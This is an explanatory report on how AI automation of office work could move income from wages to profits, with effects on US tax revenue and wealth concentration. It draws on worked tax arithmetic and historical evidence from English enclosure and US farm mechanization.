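# Who benefits from the automation of knowledge work by AI: tax revenue, wealth concentration and transition policy

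## How wages, profits and tax revenue are connected

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is analysis, text, code, decisions or advice, as in accounting, law, software and administration. In the United States, knowledge workers earn a large part of all wages, and taxes on wages fund most federal spending on pensions, health care and income support. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a growing share of this work, some of the income that workers now receive as pay may go to company owners as profit. Governments usually collect less from a dollar of profit than from a dollar of pay, and company ownership is far more concentrated than employment. The shift could therefore reduce public revenue just as more people need public support, and it could concentrate wealth in fewer hands. Economists disagree about how serious either problem is.

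As of late 2026, AI models can do much of the work done in an office. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching a topic, drafting summaries and analyzing data. Replacing a whole employee is harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models routine tasks from their own employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment, and a person would have had to fix every piece of work. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because a model now does it acceptably most of the time. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra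 at real work?*, and none of them met the employee standard either.

That is one small organization with high standards. Employers can hire fewer people even if AI doesn't meet those standards. If three analysts can check and finish AI drafts of what four used to write, the employer needs one fewer analyst.

### Which taxes fall on which income

Labor income is what people receive for working, including wages, salaries, bonuses, and benefits such as employer health insurance. Capital income comes from owning assets and includes profits, dividends, interest, rent and capital gains (the rise in an asset's price). The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is roughly capital income, but the split is inexact because some earnings, such as those of a dentist who owns a practice, combine labor and capital income.

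In the United States the main taxes line up with these incomes as follows.

- The individual income tax applies to wages at rates that climb from 10% to 37%, under the 2026 schedule in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) (the IRS is the federal tax agency). It also reaches interest, rent and the profits of many unincorporated businesses.
- Payroll taxes apply to earnings from work and nothing else. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, worker and employer each pay 6.2% on earnings up to $184,500 for Social Security, the public pension, and 1.45% without any ceiling for Medicare, the health program for older people.
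- The corporate income tax takes 21% of a company's profit after it has deducted its costs, wages among them.
- Dividends and long-term capital gains mostly bear 0%, 15% or 20%, depending on the owner's income. With a surcharge the top rate is 23.8%, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* notes. The tax on a gain comes due only when the owner sells, and heirs generally escape it on gains from before the owner's death.
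- Consumption taxes reach both kinds of income, at the moment people spend it. In the United States these are mainly state sales taxes; many other countries lean on a value-added tax.

About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor income. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, gives a higher figure of 84% for 2024 because it treats all individual and payroll taxes as taxes on labor income. The lower figure leaves out the part of individual income tax revenue that comes from business and investment income, which is about a fifth according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The corporate tax supplied 9% of federal revenue in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Tax System in 2024* (2024).

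### Six claims that people tend to run together

A tax base is the total income, spending or property to which a tax applies. Tax-base erosion occurs when that base shrinks relative to the whole economy. The argument that AI will erode the tax base and that governments must respond consists of six claims, any of which could be false even if others are true.

1. AI displaces workers, meaning that they lose jobs or tasks to it. This could stay small if models remain assistants whose work people must check, or if demand for cheaper services grows fast enough to keep everyone busy.
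2. The labor share falls. It need not, even with heavy job losses. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, construct a case in which AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time while the labor share stays put, because those who still have jobs work longer hours or become more skilled.
3. Revenue grows more slowly than the economy, or falls outright. For that, capital has to bear less tax than labor in practice, and legislators have to leave the rates alone.
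4. Wealth concentrates. This can happen while revenue is perfectly healthy, if the gains go to a few firms' shareholders who pay their taxes. It can also fail to happen, if competition hands the gains to customers or if ownership is broad.
5. Existing support cannot cope. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, as Dynan and colleagues describe it, and it pays nothing to someone who has already taken a worse job. A slow change, with people retiring out of shrinking occupations, might never put much strain on it.
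6. Governments therefore need transition policy: public measures that spread the gains of automation or reduce the losses while the economy adjusts. Some of these measures are adjustment support for displaced workers, such as retraining. Others are redistribution, which moves income or wealth between people through taxes, payments, services or shared ownership. A real problem doesn't guarantee a remedy that works, and the usual objections are that retraining may achieve little and that long benefits may slow the search for a job.

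The effect of mass layoffs on tax revenue depends heavily on who gets the money that employers no longer pay in wages, which a layoff forecast alone does not show.

### A formula for revenue

The claim about revenue has a simple arithmetic core. Treat everything the economy produces in a year (GDP) as either labor income or capital income. Call the labor share sL. Call the effective tax rates on labor and capital tL and tK, where "effective" means tax actually paid as a share of income, after deductions, deferral and exemptions. Then

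revenue/GDP = tL·sL + tK·(1 − sL)

Suppose labor income is taxed at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labor receives 60% of GDP, tax revenue is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 24% of GDP. If labor's share falls to 50%, revenue falls to 22.5% of GDP. GDP would then have to be 6.7% larger (24/22.5 ≈ 1.067) for the government to collect as many dollars as before.

The revenue loss depends on the gap between the two tax rates. Each percentage point of GDP that moves from labor to capital costs the government tL − tK, here 0.15% of GDP. If capital were taxed at 25%, the same ten-point shift would reduce revenue only from 28% to 27.5% of GDP, and growth of 1.8% would make up the loss. If the two rates were equal, the shift would not reduce revenue.

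The 30% and 15% are round numbers for illustration. (Actual federal receipts were 17.3% of GDP in fiscal 2025, according to the *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does budget analysis for Congress.) Dynan and colleagues also arrive at 15% for capital income in the top fifth of households, though their estimate involves a lot of judgment. For new investments that earn just enough to cover their funding, they use 10%, a rough average of CBO's tax rates on such investments. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combine the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on shareholders' gains to get 28%. They assume that AI income divides evenly between the two groups, which gives 19%, and then lower that to 15% to account for evasion. They compare this with 25.9%, the average federal tax rate on all the income of the top fifth, so their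 gap is 11 points, compared with 15 in the example above. Economists disagree about how lightly capital is taxed.

The formula also assumes that tL stays constant, which is unlikely. If AI removes mostly well-paid jobs, the average tax rate on the remaining wages will drop, and revenue will fall by more than the labor share implies. If AI instead raises the pay of top earners, income tax receipts will rise but payroll tax receipts will fall, because more earnings will be above the Social Security ceiling.

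### One salary of $150,000

Suppose an unmarried worker with no children earns a salary of $150,000 in 2026 and has no other income. The standard deduction is $16,100 (IRS, 2025), which leaves $133,900 of taxable income. The tax on the first $105,700 is $17,966, and the 24% tax on the remaining $28,200 adds $6,768, for a total income tax of $24,734. The worker and the employer each pay 7.65% in payroll tax, or $22,950 together. The federal government therefore collects $47,684, which is 29.5% of the employer's total cost of $161,475 (the salary plus the employer's half of the payroll tax).

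If AI takes over the job, the employer stops spending the $161,475. This example leaves out state taxes and other benefits, and assumes that running the AI costs almost nothing.

| Who ends up with the $161,475 | Federal tax in the first year |
|---|---|
| The worker, as before | $47,684 |
| The employer, which retains the profit | $33,910 |
| The employer, which pays the profit out to shareholders at the 15% rate | $53,045 |
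| A US vendor of AI | $0 to $33,910 |
| Customers, through lower prices | $0 |
| A foreign vendor of AI | $0 |
| The employer (retaining the profit), while the worker finds a job at $100,000 | $62,380 |
| Customers, while the worker finds a job at $100,000 | $28,470 |

If the employer keeps the saving, its taxable profit rises by the full amount and it pays 21% of that, or $33,910, in corporate tax. That is $13,774 less than the government got from the salary. If the company pays out the other $127,565 as dividends to people taxed at 15%, the government collects another $19,135, and the total exceeds the tax on the salary. At the top rate of 23.8%, the total would be $64,270. So the published rates alone don't show that capital is taxed less than wages. The advantage comes from profit that companies retain, from shareholders who don't sell, and from the large holdings in retirement accounts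 and charitable endowments, which are mostly sheltered from tax. At the 28% rate that Dynan and colleagues use for unusually high profits, the government would eventually collect about $45,400 on this income, nearly what it collected on the salary. At their blended 15% rate, it would collect about $24,200.

A vendor with few competitors could charge the employer almost all of what it saves. The employer deducts the fee, its own profit doesn't change, and the income becomes the vendor's profit. Much of that profit is economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to bring the service into use. If the whole fee is taxable profit, the government again gets $33,910. Price and Suresh, who model AI under monopoly pricing, conclude that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor. For the salary in this example, a rate of 29.5% would be enough if the vendor paid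 it on the whole fee. The vendor may not, because AI companies are spending heavily on data centers and the 2025 tax law lets firms deduct more of their investment up front. A vendor with enough of these deductions owes nothing this year and pays more later. In the first four months of fiscal 2026, corporate tax receipts were 16% lower than a year before, while payroll tax receipts were 4% higher, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026).

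Competition among vendors and among employers could instead push prices down until customers receive the entire saving. Households don't owe income tax on a price cut, so their saving produces no tax revenue at first. Business customers are an exception, since lower costs raise their profits. Households will spend the money on something else, and the sellers will owe tax, so the government recovers some revenue. Price and Suresh worry about this happening across the whole economy at once. Prices and dollar incomes would then fall even if real output held up, and tax receipts would fall with them.

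When the gains go to a foreigner, the effect on US tax revenue depends on what the foreigner owns. If the employer pays a vendor abroad that has no taxable presence in the United States, the fee reduces American profits and the vendor's government taxes the income. Some such payments face a US withholding tax, which treaties often reduce or remove. If the foreigner holds shares in the American employer, the US government still collects the $33,910 of corporate tax and loses mainly the tax on the shareholder.

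If the displaced worker finds a new job at $100,000, the government collects $13,170 in income tax and $15,300 in payroll tax, a total of $28,470. Pay is a third lower than before, but tax is 40% lower because the income tax is progressive. The government also collects any tax on the employer's saving. If the employer retains the profit, total revenue is $62,380, well above the starting point, because the economy now has the worker's new output as well as the old output. Re-employment therefore affects revenue more in this example than whether profits are taxed at 21% or 29.5%. But re-employment takes time, and Price and Suresh find that the budget would suffer as much as in a recession even if displaced workers eventually found jobs at similar pay.

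### Three meanings of "revenue falls"

People who say that AI will reduce tax revenue may mean that the government will collect fewer dollars, that it will collect a smaller share of GDP, or that its revenue will buy less of what the public expects from it. One of these can easily be true while another is false. In the earlier example, the labor share fell from 60% to 50%. If the economy also grows from $100 to $110, with no inflation, revenue rises from $24 to $24.75 but falls from 24% to 22.5% of GDP. If the cost of schools, clinics and pensions, which used to be $24, grows as fast as the economy, it reaches $26.40 and the government is $1.65 short. If that cost stays the same, the government has 75 cents left over.

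Most serious current estimates concern the second and third meanings. Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, cited in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, roughly half of what the same growth would bring if the labor and capital shares held steady. Even without AI, revenue can rise in dollars but grow more slowly than spending. In the first eleven months of fiscal 2026, federal receipts rose 3% and outlays rose 4%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

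Dynan and colleagues note that federal revenue as a share of GDP has shown no trend over the past six decades, although the labor share declined during part of that time. They attribute this stability to policymakers, who have generally acted to keep revenue roughly in line with the economy. The formula shows what would happen if Congress took no such action.

The cost of public services is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it also depends on wages. A school has to pay teachers enough to keep them from leaving for other work, so its costs rise when pay elsewhere rises, even if it teaches no more children. Social Security bases a new retiree's benefit on wages and then adjusts it for prices. An AI boom that raised most people's pay would therefore make existing services more expensive, while one that held pay down would make them cheaper to run but leave more people needing help.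 Other costs could rise in either case. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, point to longer lives (and so more years of pensions and Medicare), higher interest on the federal debt, and an arms race in military AI.

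## Historical evidence: the enclosure of English common land

People who expect AI to enrich a few owners at everyone else's expense often compare it with enclosure, the process that turned England's shared farmland into private farms. Economic historians have spent decades measuring who gained and who lost. Enclosure is also relevant to tax policy because England then funded poor relief by taxing property rather than wages.

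### How an enclosure worked

In an open-field village, each farmer's land lay in narrow strips scattered over several huge fields, usually three. Farmers had clear rights to their own strips, but they had to agree on crops and timing because everyone's animals grazed the whole field after the harvest. Beyond the fields lay the commons: meadow, rough pasture, marsh and woodland where local people could graze a cow, cut turf for fuel or dig clay. A common usually had an owner, often the lord of the manor, but the villagers had rights to use it. Some of these rights belonged by law to whoever held a particular farm or cottage, and others rested only on custom. In 1750 people still held land this way in over a third of English parishes, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. The freemen of Oxford have used one surviving common, Port Meadow, as pasture since Saxon times, according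 to the University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons*.

Enclosure replaced the strips and commons with compact, fenced farms and abolished the rights of use. At first a parish could enclose completely only if every landowner agreed, which was easiest where there were few of them. In the eighteenth century Parliament provided a way to enclose without unanimous consent, which Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) describe in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*. Landowners sent Parliament a draft bill and a list of every owner in the parish, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented. By custom, Parliament expected the owners of about three quarters of the land by value to be in favor, though some bills passed with less. The law set no threshold until 1836, when it became two thirds. Because consent was measured by land value, one large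 owner could outweigh dozens of small ones. People who used the common but owned no land could petition against the bill, but their consent didn't count.

Once the bill passed, it bound everyone. Commissioners, usually three of them, had the parish surveyed, heard claims and published an award that divided the land. In the Wiltshire parish of Kingston Deverill this took three years. McCloskey, in *The enclosure of open fields* (1972), counts about 5,000 enclosure acts over a century and a half, and at least as many voluntary agreements.

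### Who received land

The commissioners gave out land according to legal rights. A farmer with strips got a compact block of similar value. The lord of the manor got land for giving up rights over the common. The owner of the tithe, a claim to a tenth of the parish's produce, usually gave it up for land too, on generous terms. By one estimate that Heldring and colleagues cite, tithe owners received about a fifth of the open fields, and the other landowners had to pay for the fencing. In the Northamptonshire parish of West Haddon, which the historian J. M. Neeson studied, the lord of the manor had 262 acres and the tithe before enclosure, and 600 acres after it.

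Cottagers with a legal right to graze a cow got some compensation, but often too little to feed the cow. In Burton Latimer, also in Neeson's study, the commissioners gave the cottagers about 73 acres in place of 800 acres of rough pasture. People who had cut turf or gathered fuel by custom generally got nothing, because customary use did not count as property. Historians have found little corruption among the commissioners, who were careful about property rights.

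Landowners also had to pay for the lawyers, the survey, the roads and the fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an average of at least £12 an acre, so the owner of 20 acres might owe £240, or nearly five years' income from such a farm. Many small owners sold their land, and in West Haddon the number of landowners fell by 18%.

How much families lost with the commons is harder to establish. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, argues that historians had underrated the loss. She valued common rights using the prices at which people traded the rights or their products, or the prices of similar goods where there was no trade. Women and children had made the most use of the commons, so enclosure reduced what they could contribute and made families more dependent on wages. An acre of one's own was also a poor substitute for common grazing. Tan, in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*,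 proposes that open fields served partly to make cow-keeping cheaper to organize.

The main objection is that many laborers had no cow rights to lose. *Parliamentary enclosure and the emergence of an English agricultural proletariat* (2001) covers ten settlements in the south and east Midlands, and most laborers in these settlements had no common rights before enclosure. Both findings could be right if poor families mainly gathered fuel and food without a legal right to do so. However, ten settlements are too few to show what was normal in the rest of the country.

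### Did enclosure create wealth or move it?

If enclosed land produced much more food, its owners could in principle have compensated everyone who lost from enclosure and still gained. But the owners' gains came at other people's expense if output stayed about the same.

Heldring and colleagues have the most data on how enclosure affected wheat yields. They used surveys from the 1830s that covered 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of which had enclosed by act of Parliament. In a simple comparison, yields were only 3% higher in the parishes with an act. But many of the other parishes had already enclosed some land privately and had presumably benefited from it, so they are a poor comparison group.

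The researchers therefore looked for something that made enclosure more likely for reasons unrelated to a parish's farming. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed, often on technicalities. The committees that judged them had a lot of discretion and consisted mostly of members of Parliament from the area. So for each parish, the researchers calculated what share of the petitions from the 350 nearest parishes had passed. A parish was more likely to enclose by act of Parliament if its neighbors' petitions had usually passed.

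A parish in an area where every petition passed was 58 percentage points more likely to enclose than one in an area where every petition failed, and its yields were about 26% higher. If the pass rate affected yields only through enclosure, the effect of an enclosure is 0.26/0.58, or 45%. (The yield figures are differences in logarithms, which Heldring and colleagues read as percentages. Converted exactly, 0.45 would be 57%.) Applied to the value of landholdings, the same method shows a rise of 22 percentage points in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all holdings are equal) to 1 (one person owns everything) and averaged 0.74. The NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022), a summary of an earlier version, gives the increase as 30%, which is 22 points relative to that average.

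The 45% estimate looks too high for a typical parish. Parishes that enclosed by act averaged about 22 bushels of wheat an acre, and the others about 21. If enclosure had raised yields by 45%, the first group would have averaged only 15 bushels without it, far below the others. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 82%. It holds up when the researchers leave out as many as 100 of the nearest parishes, but falls to zero when they leave out more. This may be simply because parishes farther away faced different committees. But high pass rates and good farming may also have occurred in the same districts for some other reason, in which case the method fails. Summerhill, in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer*, questions both the use of neighboring parishes and whether the margins of error are wide enough.

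Heldring and colleagues' estimate of a 45% gain in yields applies to parishes that might or might not have enclosed depending on how lenient the committee was. It gives little weight to parishes that had so little to gain that they would never have petitioned. In their introduction, they estimate that the average effect across all parishes was 75% to 78% lower. In their appendix, however, 75% is the share of the gap between the 3% and 45% estimates that disappears when they switch to the average parish, and 78% is the equivalent share for inequality. Under these two readings, the average yield gain is about 11% to 14%, and the average rise in the Gini coefficient is between 5 and 8 points.

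Rents can also be used to check how much enclosure raised productivity. In records of charity-owned land, the rent on a plot rose by about 25% after enclosure, relative to unenclosed plots. McCloskey estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the rent increase by land's share of national income. If that share is 30%, the 25% increase implies a productivity gain of about 7.5%.

Robert Allen, an economic historian who worked on the same question in the 1980s and 1990s, thought even this was too much. In a sample of 231 farms from around 1770, he found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed farms, and later work put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9%. Rents rose anyway, and Allen concluded that enclosure mainly redistributed income toward landowners. Heldring and colleagues object that the sample was odd, since the agricultural writer Arthur Young gathered the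 data on his travels and apparently met some of the farmers at the York races. Summerhill concludes that Allen was right about the Midlands but that his findings can't be generalized to all of England.

The high cost of enclosing is not convincing evidence that yields rose a lot. Heldring and colleagues also argue that owners would not have paid it otherwise, but owners gained from higher rent whether it came from extra wheat, a tenant's income or land that cottagers used to graze. At a cost of £12 an acre, an extra £0.25 of rent a year is a return of only 2%, less than government bonds paid, so either the cost estimate is too high or the charity records omit part of the gain.

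Enclosure seems to have raised output modestly on average, with large gains in some places. Allen and his critics agree that landowners benefited.

Allen denies that enclosure drove workers off the land, but Heldring and colleagues associate it with higher out-migration. They found that parishes enclosed by act of Parliament were 3 percentage points more likely to be among the places that sent the largest share of their migrants to the industrial north, where the average likelihood was 5%. Those migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, and Heldring and colleagues think the pattern arose mostly because many of these parishes were already close to the northern factories.

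### Who paid for poor relief

A law of 1601 made each parish support its own poor through the poor rate, a local tax on the yearly rental value of land and buildings. Tenant farmers paid the tax because they occupied the land, but farms with high rates rented for less, so over time much of the cost fell on the owners. Landowners who had gained from enclosure therefore helped support the laborers who had lost by it.

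If the property in a parish rents for £2,000 a year, a poor rate of 15% raises £300. If enclosure raises rents by 25% and the parish updates its valuations, the same rate raises £375. A 15% tax on wages would bring in no more than before, and less if enclosure reduced the demand for labor. Social Security has the same weakness today because it relies on payroll taxes.

The poor rate also had problems. Under the Speenhamland system, some parishes used relief to top up low wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, notes that this paid men to stay in the countryside, which slowed migration to the towns. It also let farmers pay less than a living wage, at the expense of other ratepayers. Because the tax was local, a parish with many poor people and little valuable property had to set a high rate. A state that loses office jobs to AI while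 the profits go to companies elsewhere would face a similar problem.

The new Poor Law of 1834 aimed to end support for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, and it made workhouses unpleasant on purpose so that only the desperate would apply. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years, although the tax base hadn't collapsed. Most people still had no vote, and a Parliament elected by property owners had decided to spend less of the owners' money. A payroll tax is safer in this respect, because workers who have paid in for decades regard their pension as something they have earned, and legislators hesitate to cut it. A tax on property or profits would therefore protect social support against a falling labor share, but the people who pay the tax could still press legislators to cut that support.

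### Wages that lagged behind output

Enclosure overlapped with the early Industrial Revolution, when British wages grew more slowly than output. Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. On the figures Allen uses, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

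In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital, which raised the rate of profit from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. Once they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, wages began to rise along with output. Enclosure plays no part in this explanation, so Engels' pause is evidence about machines and wages rather than the loss of the commons.

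In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of it. Newer data show that output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 18% when calculated with Allen's own price index. The gap was therefore narrower than in the headline figures. Other researchers have estimated wage gains of 35% and 46.5%, which would leave little or no gap, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

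The more important dispute is about prices. To find out whether workers could buy more, one divides their pay by the price of what they bought, which was largely food. To find labor's share of income, one has to divide pay by the price of what the economy produced:

labor share = (pay ÷ price of output) ÷ (output per worker)

Cotton cloth and other British manufactures were getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought, so a worker's pay could buy a growing amount of British output but not much more bread. Crafts calculates that labor's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%. The share going to profits also rose in Crafts's figures, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of land rents. Crafts warns economists to look elsewhere for a historical example of technology sharply reducing labor's share.

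Good evidence shows that living standards improved slowly for two generations, but the evidence that labor's share of income fell is much weaker. For tax revenue, the share matters more. If Crafts is right, revenue from a British tax on wages would have kept pace with the economy, while a tax on land would have missed much of the growth. The poor rate had this flaw, because a mill owner paid it on the mill building but not on the profits.

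### Are displaced workers like commoners?

A knowledge worker's position resembles a customary right. It provides an income as long as others honor it, but little claim to compensation when they stop. In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke makes this argument from a Marxian point of view. Lawyers, accountants and analysts had bargaining power because employers could get their expertise only by hiring them. AI lets employers rent the expertise instead, and the income goes to whoever owns the models and data centers. Timcke thinks even partly successful AI would weaken professionals in this way.

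But commoners lost a source of income that didn't depend on an employer and had to rely more on wages, whereas office workers would lose the wages themselves. England was also industrializing, and Heldring and colleagues find that the share of men working in manufacturing was about a third higher in parishes that had enclosed by act of Parliament. Farm machinery and automatic telephone switches are closer precedents for judging whether displaced accountants will find other work too. The people who lose out to automation would also be harder to identify. Enclosure commissioners could hold a meeting and record who claimed what, but when an employer hires three analysts instead of four, nobody knows who the fourth would have been.

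### Does AI enclose common knowledge?

The other version of the analogy concerns AI training data, which Timcke describes as collective inputs to private infrastructure. Companies train their models on books, articles, software and public discussions that millions of people wrote, and then charge for access to the models.

This comparison is limited because knowledge can be copied without being used up. Enclosure reassigned legal title to a fixed amount of land, and cottagers could no longer graze their cows on the fenced pasture. When a company trains a model on an encyclopedia, everyone can still read the encyclopedia, and no one loses title to it.

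A translator whose published work helped train a model may still lose clients to that model, but the translator would be losing income to competition, not access to a shared resource. The supply of shared knowledge could also shrink if people take their questions to a private model and stop answering each other in public. Some of what AI needs is limited, such as chips, electricity and sites for data centers. A company that bought exclusive rights to an archive once open to everyone would be enclosing it in nearly the old sense.

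Much of the training material was never common property. The copyright in a recent novel, for example, belongs to the novelist or the publisher. If training on the novel without permission was wrong, the AI company owes money to the copyright holder, not to the public. Material out of copyright is free for anyone to use, including AI companies.

### Is the public owed a dividend?

Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), an essay by Jay Chaudhary, argues that the wealth AI creates should count as a new kind of commons and proposes using it to fund regular cash payments to everyone. The essay mentions public training data and public spending on infrastructure, but its moral argument rests mainly on Chaudhary's expectation that the largest fortunes will come from AI systems that improve themselves with little human direction. If no person did the work, the essay argues, no person or company can claim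 to deserve all of the proceeds. The proposal is modeled on Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

The first step of this argument is doubtful, because somebody still pays for the chips and electricity and bears the loss if the system proves useless. The owner of an automatic loom keeps the cloth although no weaver made it. Even if the companies don't deserve the money, the public doesn't necessarily own it, and it isn't clear which public would. People all over the world wrote the training data, so a payment to residents of the United States would leave out many of those with the best claim. Alaska doesn't have this difficulty because the state owned the land that the oil came from, and the dividend passes on some of what the oil companies paid the state.

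Enclosure therefore gives little support to the idea that the public is owed a dividend as compensation for something taken. The poor rate is a better precedent for a dividend. Parliament taxed property because property owners could pay and the parish had poor people to support, and no one had to prove that a landowner had taken anything. A legislature could tax AI profits on the same grounds, and the case would be stronger where those profits are economic rent, since taxing rent does little to discourage investment.

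When West Haddon was enclosed, many small landowners received a plot with a sound legal title but soon sold it, because they needed money or the plot was too small to be worth keeping. If a government gave people a stake in AI through shares they could sell, they might soon sell those too. Yearly payments from a fund that no individual can sell would avoid this problem.

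## Historical evidence: workers displaced by farm machines and telephone switches

In 1910 about a third of American workers worked on farms. By 1954 a tenth did, and today the figure is under 2%. Food became cheaper, other industries hired the displaced farm workers, and the country grew much richer. Economists often cite this history when someone predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether the farmhands themselves did well, by matching the same people's records from one census to the next.

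### How fast farm work shrank

Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, count 12.1 million farm workers in 1910. In 1954, 9.6 million people still did some farm work, but many worked only part of the year, so their combined work equaled about 6 million full-time jobs. Total hours of farm work fell by 47% while the population grew by 80%.

The main new machine was the gasoline tractor. Manufacturers sold the first ones in 1902, but these weighed ten tons or more, and farms had only about 1,000 of them in 1910. Ford's much smaller Fordson, launched in 1917, could plow but sat too low to drive over growing corn or cotton. International Harvester solved that problem with the Farmall in 1925. Farms had nearly a million tractors by 1930 and 4.3 million by 1954. Adoption leveled off around 1960, almost sixty years after the first sale.

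Farming's share of employment fell by about half a percentage point a year between 1910 and 1954. At that pace, much of the decline could happen as older farmers retired and their children chose other work. Better-paid jobs in town would have drawn people away even without tractors, so not everyone who left was displaced. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, quotes a government estimate that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours of work in 1944, equivalent to about 850,000 workers. That was 8% of the labor that farming needed.

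### What the economy gained

Steckel and White ask how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 if nobody had invented the tractor. They imagine farmers going back to horses and mules but keeping modern seed and fertilizer. The animals have to eat, so about 22 of every 100 acres would have gone to feeding them. Growing the 1954 crops this way would have taken 14.4 million full-time workers instead of 5.98 million. The other 8.42 million would have had to leave jobs in industries such as manufacturing, where pay averaged $1.65 an hour. In a year of 2,000 hours, the lost output comes to

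8.42 million × 2,000 × $1.65 = $27.8 billion

Smaller items, such as lost exports and the saving on tractor fuel, bring the total to $29.2 billion, or 8.0% of national output that year. When Steckel and White also allow for the tractor's effect on corn yields, the figure rises to 8.5%.

About 95% of this gain is the value of what former farm workers produced in other jobs. The calculation assumes that all of them found work at the average industrial wage. By the same arithmetic, the gain would be about 6% if a quarter of them had found no work, and less than half a percent if none of them had found any. Steckel and White acknowledge that the benefit depends on other jobs being available. Their estimate doesn't show who received the gain, although falling food prices passed much of it to everyone who bought food.

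### What happened to the farmhands

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, matched men who worked in farming in 1910 to their entries in the 1920 census, and compared counties by how much the value of farm equipment per acre had grown. Farmers may have bought machines to replace workers who had already left for factories, which could make a simple comparison misleading. French therefore used the ruggedness of farmland to predict how much equipment farmers would buy, since tractors work badly on steep, uneven ground. Ruggedness had no clear relation to farm productivity in 1900, but by 1920 rugged counties had fallen behind. The equipment growth predicted from ruggedness had no detectable effect on whether white-collar workers or general laborers changed occupation, which suggests that the method isn't picking up some wider difference between counties.

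In counties where farm equipment grew one standard deviation faster (a typical difference between counties), hired hands were about 10 percentage points more likely to have left farming by 1920. The effect on farmers and their relatives was about a quarter as large and could be due to chance. The hired hands were no less likely to have a job and no more likely to have moved to another county. But those who left farming in the counties that mechanized most went into lower-paid occupations than those who left elsewhere. This result is less certain because the displaced men may have been less capable to begin with, though French finds no difference in their literacy. Output per farm worker rose in the same counties, so the farmers who stayed did well.

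The effects lasted into the next generation. Among sons who had left farming by 1940, the sons of farmers earned about 16% more for each additional standard deviation of equipment growth in the father's county. Sons whose fathers had left farming in heavily mechanizing counties earned less than those whose fathers had left farming elsewhere.

French roughly estimates that machines explain at most 9% of the moves out of farming in that decade. Most people who left did so for better pay. To weigh the gains against the losses, French built an economic model and fitted it to these results. In the model, the new machines leave 84% of people better off over their lifetimes and 16% worse off. The losses equal 11% of the gains, so the winners could have fully compensated the losers and still been better off.

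Eisner followed men in the Midwest for longer, from 1910 to 1930 and 1940. Early tractors suited wheat and hay better than corn, so Eisner used each county's crops in 1910 to predict where farmers would adopt them, and compared farm workers with other workers in the same county. For each additional tractor per 100 acres, men who had worked in farming in 1910 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a job in 1930, mostly because they had stopped looking for one. But in 1930 the country had nearly a million tractors for about a billion acres of farmland, or about 0.1 per 100 acres. At that average the effect is under 2 points, though the Midwest had more tractors than other regions. By 1940 the estimated effect was a quarter as large.

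Boys who grew up on farms near many tractors were more likely to be farming as adults, which fits the idea that young people can learn to work with a new machine while older workers struggle. They were also less likely to have attended high school, and they earned less in wages. The census didn't record farm profits in full, so their total income may not have been lower. Eisner also found sizable differences in a similar comparison for 1900 to 1910, before farms had tractors, so something else about wheat and hay counties may explain part of the results.

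French and Eisner disagree about schooling. French's estimates suggest that farmers' sons got more of it where farms mechanized. Both find that the losses fell on people who were already working, and neither finds that those workers moved away for better opportunities.

### When there were no other jobs

The farm population fell from 32 million in 1920 to 30.5 million in 1927. During the Depression, the farm population grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, even though crop prices had collapsed. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, matched 9.3 million men between the 1930 and 1940 censuses to see where they went. The 1940 census also recorded where people had lived in 1935, which shows the moves made in the worst years.

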